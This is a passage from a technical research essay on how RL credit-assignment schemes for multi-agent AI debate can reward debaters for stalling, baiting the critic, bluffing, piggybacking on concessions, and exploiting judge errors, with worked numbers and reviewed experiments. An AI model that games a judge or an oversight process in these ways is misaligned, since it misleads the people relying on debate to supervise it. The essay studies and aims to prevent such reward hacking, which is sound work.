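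*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves the general rule for a single agent. Inserting a turn that changes nothing lowers the credit of every earlier turn by (1 − γ) times the discounted value of the rewards still to come, an effect the paper calls a length tax. The proof also covers negative rewards, for which an empty turn raises earlier credit instead. The first empty turn raises the loser's credit of −0.656 by 0.066.

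Even a mild discount can strongly favor short attempts. Ma and colleagues trained agents on tasks in simulated phone and computer apps and looked at groups of attempts that had all succeeded. With γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92–94% of the groups. Recalculating credit for the same attempts with γ = 1 reduced this to 5–16%. Models trained with the discount learned to take fewer turns, and their task completion rates were 3 to 13 percentage points lower than those of models trained without it, with most of the losses on medium and hard tasks.

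These agents had no opponent and never received a negative final reward, so they learned to hurry. Game programs can also have an incentive to delay a loss. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that discounts by 1% per half-move in its search so that it finishes won games sooner, and notes that this also makes a delayed loss less negative. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) deliberately rewards late losses, partly because a long game gives a player in difficulty more chances to recover. A recovery in chess usually means that the opponent made a mistake, but a debater may recover only because the judge made one.

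In debates with a fixed number of turns, nobody can stall this way, and discounting only changes how fast the model learns each turn. In a three-turn debate with γ = 0.9, the proposal gets 81% of the verdict, the critique 90% and the rebuttal all of it, so the model learns slowest on the proposal, which is the turn that Kenton and colleagues deploy. Debates are short and their rewards are bounded, so a trainer can set γ to 1.

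### Stalling by writing longer turns

A debater can also stall within a turn. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* introduced it, averages the loss over the tokens of each output, so every token in an output of length L gets the advantage divided by L. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this favours short outputs among successes and long outputs among failures, because a long failure spreads its penalty over more tokens.

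The three-turn debate shows when this matters. After C1, the proposer's expected verdict is 0.30, so with a fixed baseline of 0.50 its rebuttals have an average advantage of −0.20. Suppose the first token determines whether the rebuttal is 50 or 200 tokens long, and both lengths do equally well. On average, that token gets −0.20/50 = −0.004 if it starts the short rebuttal and −0.20/200 = −0.001 if it starts the long one. Training pushes down the probability of both, but pushes harder on the short one. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the long rebuttal becomes more likely.

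If the critic had conceded and the proposer could expect more than 0.50, the signs would flip and training would favour the short rebuttal. The debater therefore learns to write short rebuttals when it is winning and long ones when it is losing. A baseline of 0.30 for this turn would remove the preference by making both averages zero. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias is minor in GRPO because positive and negative contributions roughly balance within a training step, but that balance holds only over the whole group and not among the rebuttals to a damaging critique.

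Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. With GRPO, its answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. When they removed the divisions by length and by the group's standard deviation, this growth stopped and wrong answers became much shorter. They also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, and found the division by length in all of them. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) likewise found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones in GRPO training, though harder questions may explain part of that gap.

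Some multi-turn versions of GRPO also divide by the number of turns. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) shows that, among runs with equal reward, this gives each turn of a shorter run a larger update. Its inequality implies that when both runs fail, each turn of the shorter one gets a larger penalty, so a losing debater gains by adding turns. The paper instead concludes that training always favours fewer turns, because it mistakenly assigns the smaller penalty to the shorter failed run.

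The usual alternative is to divide by the total number of tokens in the batch. This gives every token the same weight, so long failures no longer receive a smaller penalty per token, but long runs influence the model more than short ones. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a side effect in models that run code to solve mathematics problems. These models tend to retry failed calls, which makes their unsuccessful runs longer. Weighting by length turned the net credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches, including credit for calls that had worked. A debater who writes a long, honest correction but still loses could be penalized in the same way.

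Changing the rules of the debate is more direct. Kenton and colleagues capped the length of a critique. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges decided when to end a debate, and their score included a penalty for its length. This gave judges a reason to stop once they expected to learn too little from another turn, and debaters a reason not to waste the judge's time.

### Empty turns and repeated turns

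Prefix differences give an empty turn zero credit because they reward the change in the judge's probability, and an empty turn doesn't change it. If the trainer instead rewarded the proposer with the probability itself after each turn, a proposer at 0.70 could collect another 0.70 for every empty turn.

Trainers have run into this problem with step-by-step scores for mathematical reasoning. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that a model trained on the sum of such scores kept adding "thinking" steps, which scored well, and avoided writing a solution. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) replaces each step's score with the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, which caps the total however often the model repeats itself.

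Subtracting an average score from every step can cause the opposite problem. *Stop Summation* found that such a baseline penalises answers for having more steps, and one model collapsed to single-step answers. In a debate, this would discourage stalling, but it would also discourage splitting a difficult argument into parts the judge can follow.

Leave-one-out credit and Shapley values also assign zero to an empty turn, but they treat repetition differently. Suppose the proposer adds a third turn, P3, that repeats P1 word for word. The judge gives P3 no extra weight when P1 is present, so the verdict stays at 0.60. When P1 is missing, the judge treats P3 as P1.

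- **Leave-one-out credit:** Deleting either copy now changes nothing, so P1's credit falls from 0.10 to zero and P3 gets zero as well. Repetition costs the proposer 0.10.
- **Shapley values:** The proposer's total rises from 0.258 to 0.292. With two copies, the proposal is more likely to arrive before the critique in a random order, and it is worth more there. The critic's credit rises too, from 0.158 to 0.192, because the critique is also more likely to find a proposal to attack.
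- **PageRank:** If P3 links to P1 as support, the proposer's share of the total score rises from 0.71 to 0.78. Multiplied by the proposer's advantage of +0.10, this adds 0.008. In a debate that the proposer loses, it makes the penalty larger.

### Baiting

Unlike stalling, baiting requires the debater to create a problem before solving it. Suppose the proposer in the three-turn debate leaves the gap in P1 where an attack looks devastating. The judge's probability is still 0.70 after the proposal, but the critique lowers it to 0.10 instead of 0.30. The rebuttal fills the gap, and the probability again ends at 0.60.

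| Sum of prefix differences on a debater's own turns | Original | With bait |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 |
| Critic | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The bait raises both debaters' credit by 0.20 without changing the verdict, so the game is no longer constant-sum. Let S be the total amount by which the two debaters move the judge in their own favour. S is 0.90 in the original debate and 1.30 with the bait. The verdict is 0.10 above the starting point, so the proposer's credit is (S + 0.10)/2 and the critic's is (S − 0.10)/2. The debaters compete over the net shift of 0.10, but both get more credit when S is larger.

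This common interest can outweigh the incentive to win. The verdict can differ from the starting point of 0.50 by at most 0.50, so it changes either debater's credit by at most 0.25. S has no such limit, because it can grow by almost 1 with every turn. In self-play, one model receives both credits, which sum to exactly S. The verdict cancels out, so the model gets the most reward for debates in which the judge keeps changing sides.

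Whether the proposer actually learns to set the trap depends on how much later credit the trainer passes back to P1. There are at least four possibilities:

| Changes credited to P1 | Original | With bait |
|---|---|---|
| Only the change during P1 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| All changes during the proposer's own turns | +0.50 | +0.70 |
| All changes until the proposer's next turn | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| All changes until the verdict | +0.10 | +0.10 |

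Only the scheme in the second row rewards the trap. A programmer can easily use this scheme by mistake, because reinforcement learning normally adds up an agent's later rewards, and the programmer may record rewards only when the agent acts.

The first row is purely local credit. *TRIP-Bench* (2026) uses local credit for dialogue agents. It subtracts the previous turn's reward from the current one, and no turn's advantage carries over to another. Local credit does not reward P1 for the trap, but it can reward a dishonest proposal more than an honest one. Suppose the proposer falsely claims to have checked the answer by listing all 40 numbers. The judge goes to 0.80, the critic exposes the lie, and the debate ends at 0.50. Local credit gives this proposal +0.30, compared with +0.20 for the honest one, although the verdict is worse. Critics have a similar incentive to raise objections that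 sound devastating but are easy to refute, since C1 keeps its 0.60 in the baited debate even after the proposer has answered it.

Both weaknesses arise only when the judge does not anticipate later turns. If the judge's probability were a good forecast of the final verdict, it would already account for the rebuttal and would not fall to 0.10 after the critique.

### The repair: potential-based shaping

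The simplest fix is to credit each proposer turn with everything that happens until the proposer speaks again. In the original debate, P1 gets 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 and P2 gets +0.30, for a total of 0.10. In the baited debate, the two turns get −0.40 and +0.50, which also add up to 0.10. If the trainer then gives P1 the sum of the two turns' credit, the proposer gains nothing by baiting. The critic gets 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10 for C1 in either case.

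This is an instance of potential-based reward shaping. Shaping adds intermediate rewards to help a learner, and it has a history of going wrong. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It earned a reward for getting closer but received no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Similarly, a baiting proposer earns a reward for raising the judge's probability, then lets the critic lower it so that it can earn the reward again.

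Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such faults to rewards that do not come from a potential. A potential, Φ, is a number that depends only on the current state, like height on a hill. Whatever route a walker takes, the ups and downs add up to the difference in height between the start and the end. For a step from state s to state s′, the safe form of the extra reward is

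F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding F to the ordinary reward does not change which policies are best, provided that Φ is zero once the task is over.

A trainer can apply this to debate by using the judge's probability as Φ and setting γ to 1. P1 then gets +0.20, and C1 changes the proposer's reward by −0.40. At P2, the last step, the potential drops from 0.30 to zero and the proposer receives the verdict of 0.60, so P2 gets +0.30. These rewards are the prefix differences. Counted over all turns, including the opponent's, they equal the outcome-only reward plus safe shaping. The guarantee no longer holds if the trainer leaves out the critic's −0.40.

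Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that potential-based shaping also leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds the converse, that any extra reward that isn't potential-based may change the equilibria of some game.

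*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that shaping changes each agent's total reward by the same constant whatever the agents do, so it doesn't affect what an agent gains by switching strategies. Giving an agent extra reward for the other's success does change the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player normally does best by betraying the other, giving each player the sum of both rewards makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium. Rewarding two opposing debaters for S likewise gives them a shared goal.

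Devlin and Kudenko also show that, despite this guarantee, shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach, because it affects what they try while learning. In a constant-sum debate, all equilibria give the proposer the same expected verdict, but the debaters may argue quite differently in each.

The discount factor in F must also match the one used in training. Suppose each turn's reward is the undiscounted change in the judge's probability, but the learner discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per turn. If a bluff raises the probability by 0.20 and the critic exposes it on the next turn, lowering the probability by the same amount, the bluff still has a net return of 0.20 − 0.9 × 0.20 = +0.02.

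Ma and colleagues do not set the final potential to zero, because they want failed attempts to earn some reward for partial progress. They prove that this is harmless if some policy can always complete the task, but otherwise it can lead an agent to trade success for partial completion. In a debate, if the same judge supplies both the potentials and the verdict, keeping the final potential merely counts the verdict twice. If a cheaper model supplies the intermediate probabilities, the debaters are also rewarded for convincing that model at the end, whatever the real judge decides.

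Safe shaping can only make learning faster or less noisy, and the benefit may fade. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared shaped rewards with plain win-or-loss rewards in a two-player strategy game. Shaping gave a lead of 150 Elo, the rating scale used in chess, after 24 hours of training, but only 90 after 48. The final program reached superhuman strength with only win-or-loss rewards, in games that lasted about 730 turns, so shaping is less necessary in a three-turn debate.

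### Baiting under the other schemes

Outcome-only credit gives P1 and P2 +0.10 each with or without the bait. Fixed-prefix resampling also gives P1 nothing extra for baiting, because it compares proposals by their final verdicts. Both schemes would reward baiting only if a dramatic recovery impressed the judge and raised the verdict.

To calculate credit under the other schemes, suppose the judge's probability for P1 and C1 together drops from 0.30 to 0.10 and its other seven probabilities stay the same. P2's leave-one-out credit then rises from 0.30 to 0.50, so the proposer gains the full 0.20. The critic gains nothing, because deleting C1 from the finished debate has the same effect as before.

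Shapley values reward both debaters for baiting, but less. P2's credit rises from 0.142 to 0.208 and P1's falls from 0.117 to 0.083, so the proposer gains 0.033 overall, as does the critic. Each gain is one-sixth of the 0.20 swing because the transcript containing only P1 and C1 has a weight of one-sixth in each debater's total. P1, the turn that sets the trap, loses credit, so Shapley values discourage baiting if each turn receives only its own value.

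In a graph of arguments, credit depends on the number and targets of the replies, not on the size of the swing. Suppose the critic writes a fourth turn, C2, with a single attack. If C2 attacks the rebuttal, P1 has a PageRank of 0.41. If P1 contains another tempting flaw and C2 attacks that instead, P1's PageRank rises to 0.50. As long as the proposer still wins, training reinforces the flawed proposal more strongly than one that left the critic only the rebuttal to attack.

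Scoring rules that count attacks as harmful are not necessarily safe either. Under GRASP's default settings, an argument that nobody attacks has a strength of 1. If one attack hits it with weight 1 and one reply hits the attacker with weight 1, the attacker's strength is 0.5 and the argument's is

(1 + 0.6 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) = 1.07.

An attack followed by a complete answer therefore leaves the argument stronger than if it had not been attacked. Under QuAD, the same exchange lowers the argument's strength from 0.50 to 0.38, so baiting is not rewarded. In Dung's framework, the argument is acceptable with or without the exchange.

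### Piggybacking

Suppose the judge is at 0.70 after P1. The critic then concedes that the missing step is probably easy to supply, and the judge stays at 0.70. In its next turn, the proposer quotes the concession, and the judge moves to 0.90. Neither turn would have changed the judge's mind without the other, so credit for the 0.20 increase belongs to the two turns jointly.

| Scheme | Concession, from the proposer's side | Turn that quotes it |
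|---|---|---|
| Prefix difference | 0 | +0.20 |
| Leave-one-out | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Shapley value, with P1 given | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Prefix differences give the quoting turn all the credit, and the critic loses no credit for conceding unless the trainer also counts what happens after the concession. Leave-one-out credit counts the same 0.20 twice. Shapley values split it equally, which satisfies the axioms but has little to do with how hard each turn was to write.

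Fixed-prefix resampling compares the quoting turn with other rebuttals to the same concession. If nearly all of those rebuttals also quote it, they lead to verdicts near 0.90 and the quoting turn receives about zero credit. The concession is likewise compared with other critiques. The four critiques in the earlier calculation led to an average verdict of 0.65, so the critic receives −0.25 for a concession that leads to a verdict of 0.90. Of all the schemes, this one comes closest to crediting the choice that made the difference. It still rewards a proposer for noticing a concession that it would usually miss.

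Outcome-only credit gives P1 and the quoting turn +0.40 each, with a baseline of 0.50. If every likely rebuttal would have won, this credit adds noise but no learning signal on average. If the links keep their weights from the example, the PageRank scores don't change, even though a concession has replaced the attack. With these scores, P1 gets +0.20, the quoting turn +0.08 and the critic −0.12.

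Zhang warns against treating a turn's predictive value, the information it provides and its causal effect as a single quantity. In the case of a concession, the quotation changed the judge's view, but the critic's earlier choice made the quotation possible, and neither fact determines whether the judge *should* have changed views.

A proposer can legitimately use a critic's concession when it is evidence that the proposer is right. If the judge's probability that the proposer is right goes from 0.70 to 0.90 after a concession, the odds rise from 2.3 to 1 to 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, that is justified only if critics concede this kind of point nearly four times as often to proposers who are right as to proposers who are wrong. If a critic concedes out of politeness, equally often in both cases, the concession is not evidence and the judge should stay at 0.70. A proposer that quotes such a critic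 is taking advantage of a badly trained opponent.

The credit given to critics affects how informative their concessions are. Suppose the proposal is correct and the judge would have seen through any objection, so that every critique ends at 0.90. Resampling then gives the concession zero credit, so the critic isn't penalized for honesty. The −0.25 above arises only because other critiques would have kept the judge in doubt about a correct answer. Training on the verdict therefore discourages honest concessions to the extent that the judge can be misled. Leave-one-out credit penalizes the concession itself, so it discourages honest concessions even when no objection would have worked.

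### The schemes compared

In the table below, the stalling and baiting columns show how much the proposer's total credit changes when the verdict stays at 0.60. Outcome-only credit and resampling show zero in both because they reward a turn only for better verdicts. The last column shows the credit for the turn that quotes the concession. All entries assume no discounting and no division by length, either of which can reward stalling under any scheme.

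A zero means only that the scheme itself adds no incentive. Kenton and colleagues train on the verdict alone, but they still write that the critiques and rebuttals their models learned were not what they had hoped for.

| Scheme | Stalling: repeating P1 | Baiting: a swing that is 0.20 deeper | Piggybacking: quoting a concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only credit | 0 | 0 | +0.40, as for any rebuttal that ends at 0.90 |
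| Prefix differences, own turns only | 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Prefix differences, all turns until the verdict | 0 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Leave-one-out credit | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Fixed-prefix resampling | 0 | 0 | about 0 if most rebuttals would quote it |
| Shapley values | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| PageRank times advantage | +0.01 | 0, but drawing more attacks to P1 raises its score | +0.08 |

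## Experiments that change the scheme, without an opponent

The calculations above show which behaviour each scheme rewards, but a model may learn that behaviour slowly or never find it. Only training runs can show what a model learns, and most runs that compare credit schemes involve a single agent or a team with a common goal. Finer credit often produced better models after the same number of training steps, usually by a few percentage points. These experiments show very little about how a debater would exploit a scheme, because no agent in them gains when another fails.

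### A score after every attempt

Liao and colleagues ran the most informative comparison. They gave models three attempts at each mathematics problem and five at each programming task, and an automatic checker scored every attempt. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model six times, changing only the rule for turning those scores into credit. The table shows the share of test problems that each trained version solved at least once in eight runs.

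| Credit for an attempt | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for the whole run | 56.6% | 27.9% |
| The attempt's own score | 59.0% | 30.3% |
| Change from the previous score | 59.8% | 30.4% |
| Gain over the best earlier score, a bonus for keeping a correct answer, a penalty for breaking it | 62.2% | 31.5% |
| The same, plus credit for failed attempts that led to better ones | 63.4% | 31.7% |
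| The same, plus a comparison with alternative attempts | 65.2% | 32.2% |

The second row uses more information than the first and also assigns credit differently, because the first row's single reward per run ignores most of the checker's scores. The second to fifth rows all use the same scores from the same number of runs, so the gaps between them, 4.4 points on MATH-500 and 1.4 points on LiveCodeBench, come only from how the trainer converts scores into credit.

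The method in the last row requires extra attempts. For up to five failed attempts per mathematics problem, the trainer sampled eight alternatives from the same point and compared their scores. It picked the attempts to whose text the model had assigned the lowest probability, on the theory that credit is least certain there. Picking the same number at random added nothing on MATH-500 and 0.1 points on LiveCodeBench. Liao and colleagues put the extra training time at 3% to 5%, which is surprisingly low, since five attempts with eight alternatives each would add 40 answers to the 24 in the original eight runs. Presumably few attempts qualified on most problems.

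In a further variant, the trainer used the alternatives both to measure credit and as training data. The scores rose to 69.2% and 34.5%, and training took 25% to 33% longer than without any alternatives. On MATH-500, using the alternatives to measure credit added 1.8 points, and training on them added another 4.0. A debate trainer who already generates replayed critiques and rebuttals should probably train on them too.

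Separate turn advantages gave Zeng and colleagues a large gain in their Wikipedia search task, but the gains were smaller when Liao and colleagues ran the same method on two models and four benchmarks. It matched or beat ordinary GRPO by up to 2.4 points in seven of the eight cases, and lost by 1.1 points, or one question out of 90, in the eighth. The gain was probably larger in the search task because its intermediate check was unusually informative.

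The full version of TCPO scored 0 to 2.4 points higher than GVPO, the strongest earlier method in the study, on the same benchmarks. It also raised task completion on the two test sets of AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps, from 72.6% to 74.4% and from 49.4% to 49.9%.

### Credit within a turn

A trainer can also divide a turn's credit among its tokens. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a value model with two outputs, one predicting the reward before each turn and the other before each token. The turn's advantage sets the average credit of its tokens, and the token predictions only redistribute credit around that average. Suppose a turn has an advantage of +0.2 and its three tokens have advantages of +0.5, +0.1 and −0.3. The token advantages average +0.1 and differ from that mean by +0.4, 0 and −0.4. Adding these differences to the turn's advantage gives the tokens final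 credits of +0.6, +0.2 and −0.2.

To isolate the effect of credit, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with token-level credit alone, with turn-level credit alone, and with both. The combination had the highest average success rate in simulated household tasks and in a simulated web shop. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the final method succeeded in 95.5% of the household tasks and 76.0% of the shopping tasks.

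The more useful finding for debate may be that a small value model can be enough. When Chen and colleagues kept only the first two of the value model's 28 layers, success rates were higher than with the full version, and the time spent on the value model fell by 87% in the household tasks and 91% in the shop. A small value model could give each turn of a debate its own baseline with little extra computation, though it would have to keep up with an opponent whose play changes during training.

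The evidence has two weaknesses. The error bars come from sampling the same trained model three times, so they leave out the variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues also set the strength of the token-level term separately for each benchmark, from 0.25 to 3, and someone training on a new task wouldn't know which value to use.

### Comparing a team with one of its members

Li and colleagues tested counterfactual credit in their Thinker-Solver pairs, where the Thinker's credit is the pair's result minus the result the Solver gets alone. They trained four base models with GRPO on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared this credit with a shared reward.

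On MATH500, counterfactual credit scored higher with all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 questions out of 500. Across all the benchmarks, it scored higher in 13 of 18 comparisons. The largest differences, from −12.5 to +15 points, were on a test where each question is worth 2.5 points. With GSPO, a different training algorithm, the average change over five benchmarks was about −0.1 points when both agents started from the same model and +2.4 when they started from different ones. Every figure comes from a single training run, and counterfactual credit used more computation because the Solver also had to answer alone.

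In theory, subtracting the Solver's solo result from the Thinker's reward should help little. Li and colleagues prove that it leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, because the solo result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. GRPO also already subtracts the group's mean reward, so if the trainer subtracts the same solo result from every run on a question, it cancels out and the Thinker gets the same advantages as with a shared reward. If each run has its own solo result, the subtraction adds noise. For example, when the pair succeeds 60% of the time and the Solver alone 50%, the variance of the Thinker's reward rises from 0.24 to 0.49.

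A real gain must then come from somewhere else. Li and colleagues process the raw credit further before training on it, and they change the Solver's reward to combine the pair's result with the solo result. Either change could help even if the Thinker's contribution is measured no better. In their ablation, removing the Thinker at test time lowers scores by 1.4 to 4.6 points. This shows that the Solver uses the Thinker's message, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

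### Shapley credit in name

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, applies leave-one-out credit to a larger team. A planner splits a question into subtasks, and workers search the web or run code to complete them. One 8-billion-parameter model plays every role. SHARP calculates a worker's credit by hiding that worker's output, having the planner answer again and checking whether the result changes. The planner receives the average of its workers' credits, counting negative ones as zero. Each agent's total reward is 0.9 times the team's success, plus 0.9 times its own credit, plus 0.1 times a score for valid tool calls.

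The ablation used MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. Accuracy was 47.00% without individual credit, 47.60% with credit for the planner only, 48.00% with credit for the workers only and 50.76% with both. Computing the credit nearly doubled the time for each training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

The 3.76-point gain is uncertain because the MuSiQue test set has only 200 questions. The gain corresponds to seven or eight of them, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The difference between the two versions is somewhat more reliable than this error implies, since both answered the same questions. The paper also lists 47.00% as the score of MATPO, an earlier method with only a shared reward, so it's unclear whether the version without individual credit kept the reward for valid tool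 calls. The headline 14% improvement over other teams is relative and averaged over four baselines, one of them untrained. The average score over four benchmarks rose from 30.81 with MATPO to 32.56.

One example in the paper matters more for debate than the size of the gain. A worker was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. It reported that formal parties did not exist yet, and the team answered accordingly. With the worker's output hidden, the planner guessed "Democratic-Republican", which was evidently the expected answer. The worker therefore received negative credit, and the paper classes it as harmful, although its history was right. When the verdict is wrong, leave-one-out credit penalizes whoever was correct.

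The other is the planner's reward, which creates a cooperative counterpart of baiting. Suppose there is one worker and the planner's individual credit counts in full. A planner that succeeds 90% of the time, with or without the worker, earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A planner that succeeds 60% of the time, and never without the worker, earns 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.9) = 1.08. The less accurate planner earns more because it leaves a gap for the worker to fill. Accuracy rose in the experiments, so this incentive did not dominate there, but the planner had no opponent looking for such gaps.

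Yang and colleagues cite SHARP as support for their general approach. SHARP measures one difference per worker, so it doesn't test the averaging over groups of agents that their proposal relies on.

Shapley-Coop, by Hua and colleagues, has a similar problem. It uses prompts and negotiation, without training. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan helps or harms the others and proposes a payment. Afterwards, the agents estimate what each contributed and bargain over the rewards. In the escape room, an agent whose partner heads for the door gets −1 whether or not it pulls the lever. If the partner pays it 5.5 to pull the lever, it gets 4.5 instead, so it has a reason to help.

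But the formula for settling credit after a task uses the agent's contribution to the full team in every term of the Shapley average. Because the weights add up to one, the result is again leave-one-out credit. If neither agent can gain anything alone, each could claim the whole surplus of 9, and they would have to bargain to get back to 4.5 each. Between debaters, an equal split would give each 0.5 whatever the verdict, so neither would have a reason to win.

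According to Zhang, SCAR, a 2025 method by Cao and colleagues, approximates the average by sampling. Its players are segments of one model's reasoning, which have no separate objectives.

### Paying agents to change each other's answers

Two other systems look more like debate, because agents respond to one another's answers. MAPoRL, from 2025, rewards agents for correcting and persuading others. MADA-RL rewards a critic relative to the accuracy of the models that generate the answers.

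In a simple version of the second rule, the critic's reward is 1 for a correct final answer, minus the share of generators that were right. A correct critic gets 0.25 if three of four generators were right and 0.75 if only one was. It gets nothing for agreeing when all of them were right, so the rule rewards critics for fixing mistakes. As long as the critic can't affect the generators' answers, the subtracted share is an ordinary baseline and doesn't change which behavior the reward favors.

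That condition fails once the generators read the critic's comments and answer again, or once all the roles share the same weights. The critic then gets a higher reward if the generators do badly. A bonus for persuasion has the same weakness, even if the trainer gives it only for moving another agent toward the correct answer, because an agent that is already right can't be corrected. In a team, the reward for getting the answer right discourages agents from exploiting this weakness. The trainer can't rely on that in a debate, where each debater is supposed to profit from the other side's mistakes.

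### How far the results can be compared

These methods are hard to rank by the size of their gains because the studies differ in models, tasks, budgets and available feedback. Zhang's survey includes an audit of how serious this problem is. The survey covers papers up to the end of July 2026 and counts 56 core methods for assigning credit. Only four are multi-agent methods, and all four train teams. They include SHARP and the method with a separate baseline for each agent that Feng and colleagues tested.

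Zhang checked the full text of 42 of the core papers. Seven of them propose a way to handle one agent's effect on another's behaviour. An ablation of the credit method appears in 39 papers, but only 19 fully match the model, data and budget in their comparisons, and another 21 do so in part. Ten papers repeat the training to measure how much results vary, while 21 report no uncertainty. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so these counts don't describe the whole field.

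Zhang grades the evidence for SCAR, CCPO (the method of Li and colleagues) and C3 (another counterfactual method) as "limited but suggestive", and the evidence for SHARP as strong. The grade for SHARP looks generous, since its main ablation used 200 test questions. TCPO and VETTA, which appeared after the survey's cut-off, have the same gap in their evidence. Liao and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, and Chen and colleagues repeat only the sampling.

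### What the gains say about learning speed

Training length was fixed in each of these studies, at one pass through the data for TCPO, 150 updates for VETTA and 180 for SHARP. A higher score at the end of training could mean that the model learned faster or that it would eventually level off at a higher score. For schemes that only remove noise, theory predicts faster learning, because their average update is the same as with outcome-only credit. SHARP and TCPO also change the goal of training by rewarding valid tool calls or keeping a correct answer, so both explanations are possible.

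SHARP comes closest to showing learning speed directly. On GAIA-text, a set of questions for general assistants, its score rose steadily from 27.53 to 33.70 over 180 training steps, while MATPO's fluctuated. But each step took about twice as long as it would have with a shared reward, and the experiment doesn't show which method would have scored higher given the same hardware and training time.

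Zhang found no paper that systematically answers whether a fixed amount of computation is better used on more runs with crude credit or fewer runs with precise credit. Zhang guesses that precise credit helps more as tasks get longer. By that reasoning, more runs would suit debates, which have only a few turns. TCPO did gain several points on problems with three attempts, but it had a reliable score after each attempt, whereas a debate trainer has only the judge's opinion of an unfinished argument.

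For a short debate, it seems reasonable to expect a modest gain from giving each turn its own baseline, if the baseline takes little compute. The experiments don't justify doubling the compute for every batch.

### What a team cannot reveal about an opponent

The third row of the TCPO table, which credits each turn with the change from the previous score, shows why success without an opponent is weak evidence that a scheme will work in debate. When one agent writes every turn and spoils its answer before repairing it, the loss on one turn cancels the gain on the next. An agent can gain from baiting only if the score drops on an opponent's turn and the trainer leaves that turn out of the sum. A single-agent experiment can't detect this fault because it has no opponent's turns to leave out.

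The rule in the fourth row makes the opposite error. It rewards only improvements on the best earlier score, which makes sense if only the agent can lower the score. In the three-turn debate, the rebuttal raises the proposer's chances from 0.30 to 0.60, but it earns nothing for progress because the chances were 0.70 after the proposal. If the trainer counts 0.70 as a success, the rule also penalizes the rebuttal for the damage the critic did to a good answer.

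The source of the reward also differs. Liao and colleagues used answer checkers and code tests, and Li and colleagues compared final answers with a key. An answer key can be wrong, as in the Virginia question, but eloquence can't change it. Training against a key therefore can't teach a model to impress a judge with length, confidence or a dramatic recovery.

Team members adapt to each other during training, so these experiments include some of the moving-target problem. But when one member finds a weakness in another, both usually benefit from fixing it, whereas an opponent benefits from exploiting it again. Li and colleagues leave adversarial partners to future work, and their results can't substitute for those experiments. A scheme might strongly reward baiting and still perform very well in all of these studies, because none included an opponent to bait.

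## Experiments that train debaters against each other

Only a few research groups have trained language models by making them debate each other, and none has published a comparison of credit schemes. Each group used one way of rewarding turns and varied something else, such as the judge or the number of turns. Their experiments still show which habits debaters learn when they train against an opponent. In some cases, a short calculation also shows how much the credit scheme could have contributed to those habits.

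### Two versions of every speech

In the 2024 experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter models argued about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Each debater defended an assigned answer, right or wrong. Both debaters wrote at the same time in each of the two rounds, so neither had the last word.

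The training data came from an early form of fixed-prefix resampling. One debater wrote two versions of its opening speech and then two versions of its follow-up to each, which gave four debates. Each follow-up's score was the judge's final confidence in its debate, and each opening's score was the average over the two debates that contained it. The model then learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two texts written at the same point more likely relative to the worse one. Standard DPO ignores how much better the better text was, so Arnesen and colleagues converted the difference in the judge's confidence into a target. A lead of 0.10 meant preferring the better speech 67% of the time, and a lead of 0.30 meant 89%.

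Over training, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and the model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. However, the second speech seems to have mattered little. The judge was just as accurate after one round as after two, and almost as accurate (75% against 77%) when it read speeches by models that had never seen each other's arguments. Measuring a rebuttal's credit precisely is of limited use if the rebuttal hardly helps the judge. The experiment also compared four ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward, and the plain probability worked best, but all four used the same branching.

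### A critic that agrees and then attacks

Wells and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The questions came from the two hardest levels of a set of competition mathematics problems. The judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of the debaters' model. In the two-turn version, the critic replied once to the proposal. In the four-turn version, the proposer then wrote a rebuttal and the critic replied again, so the critic spoke last in both versions.

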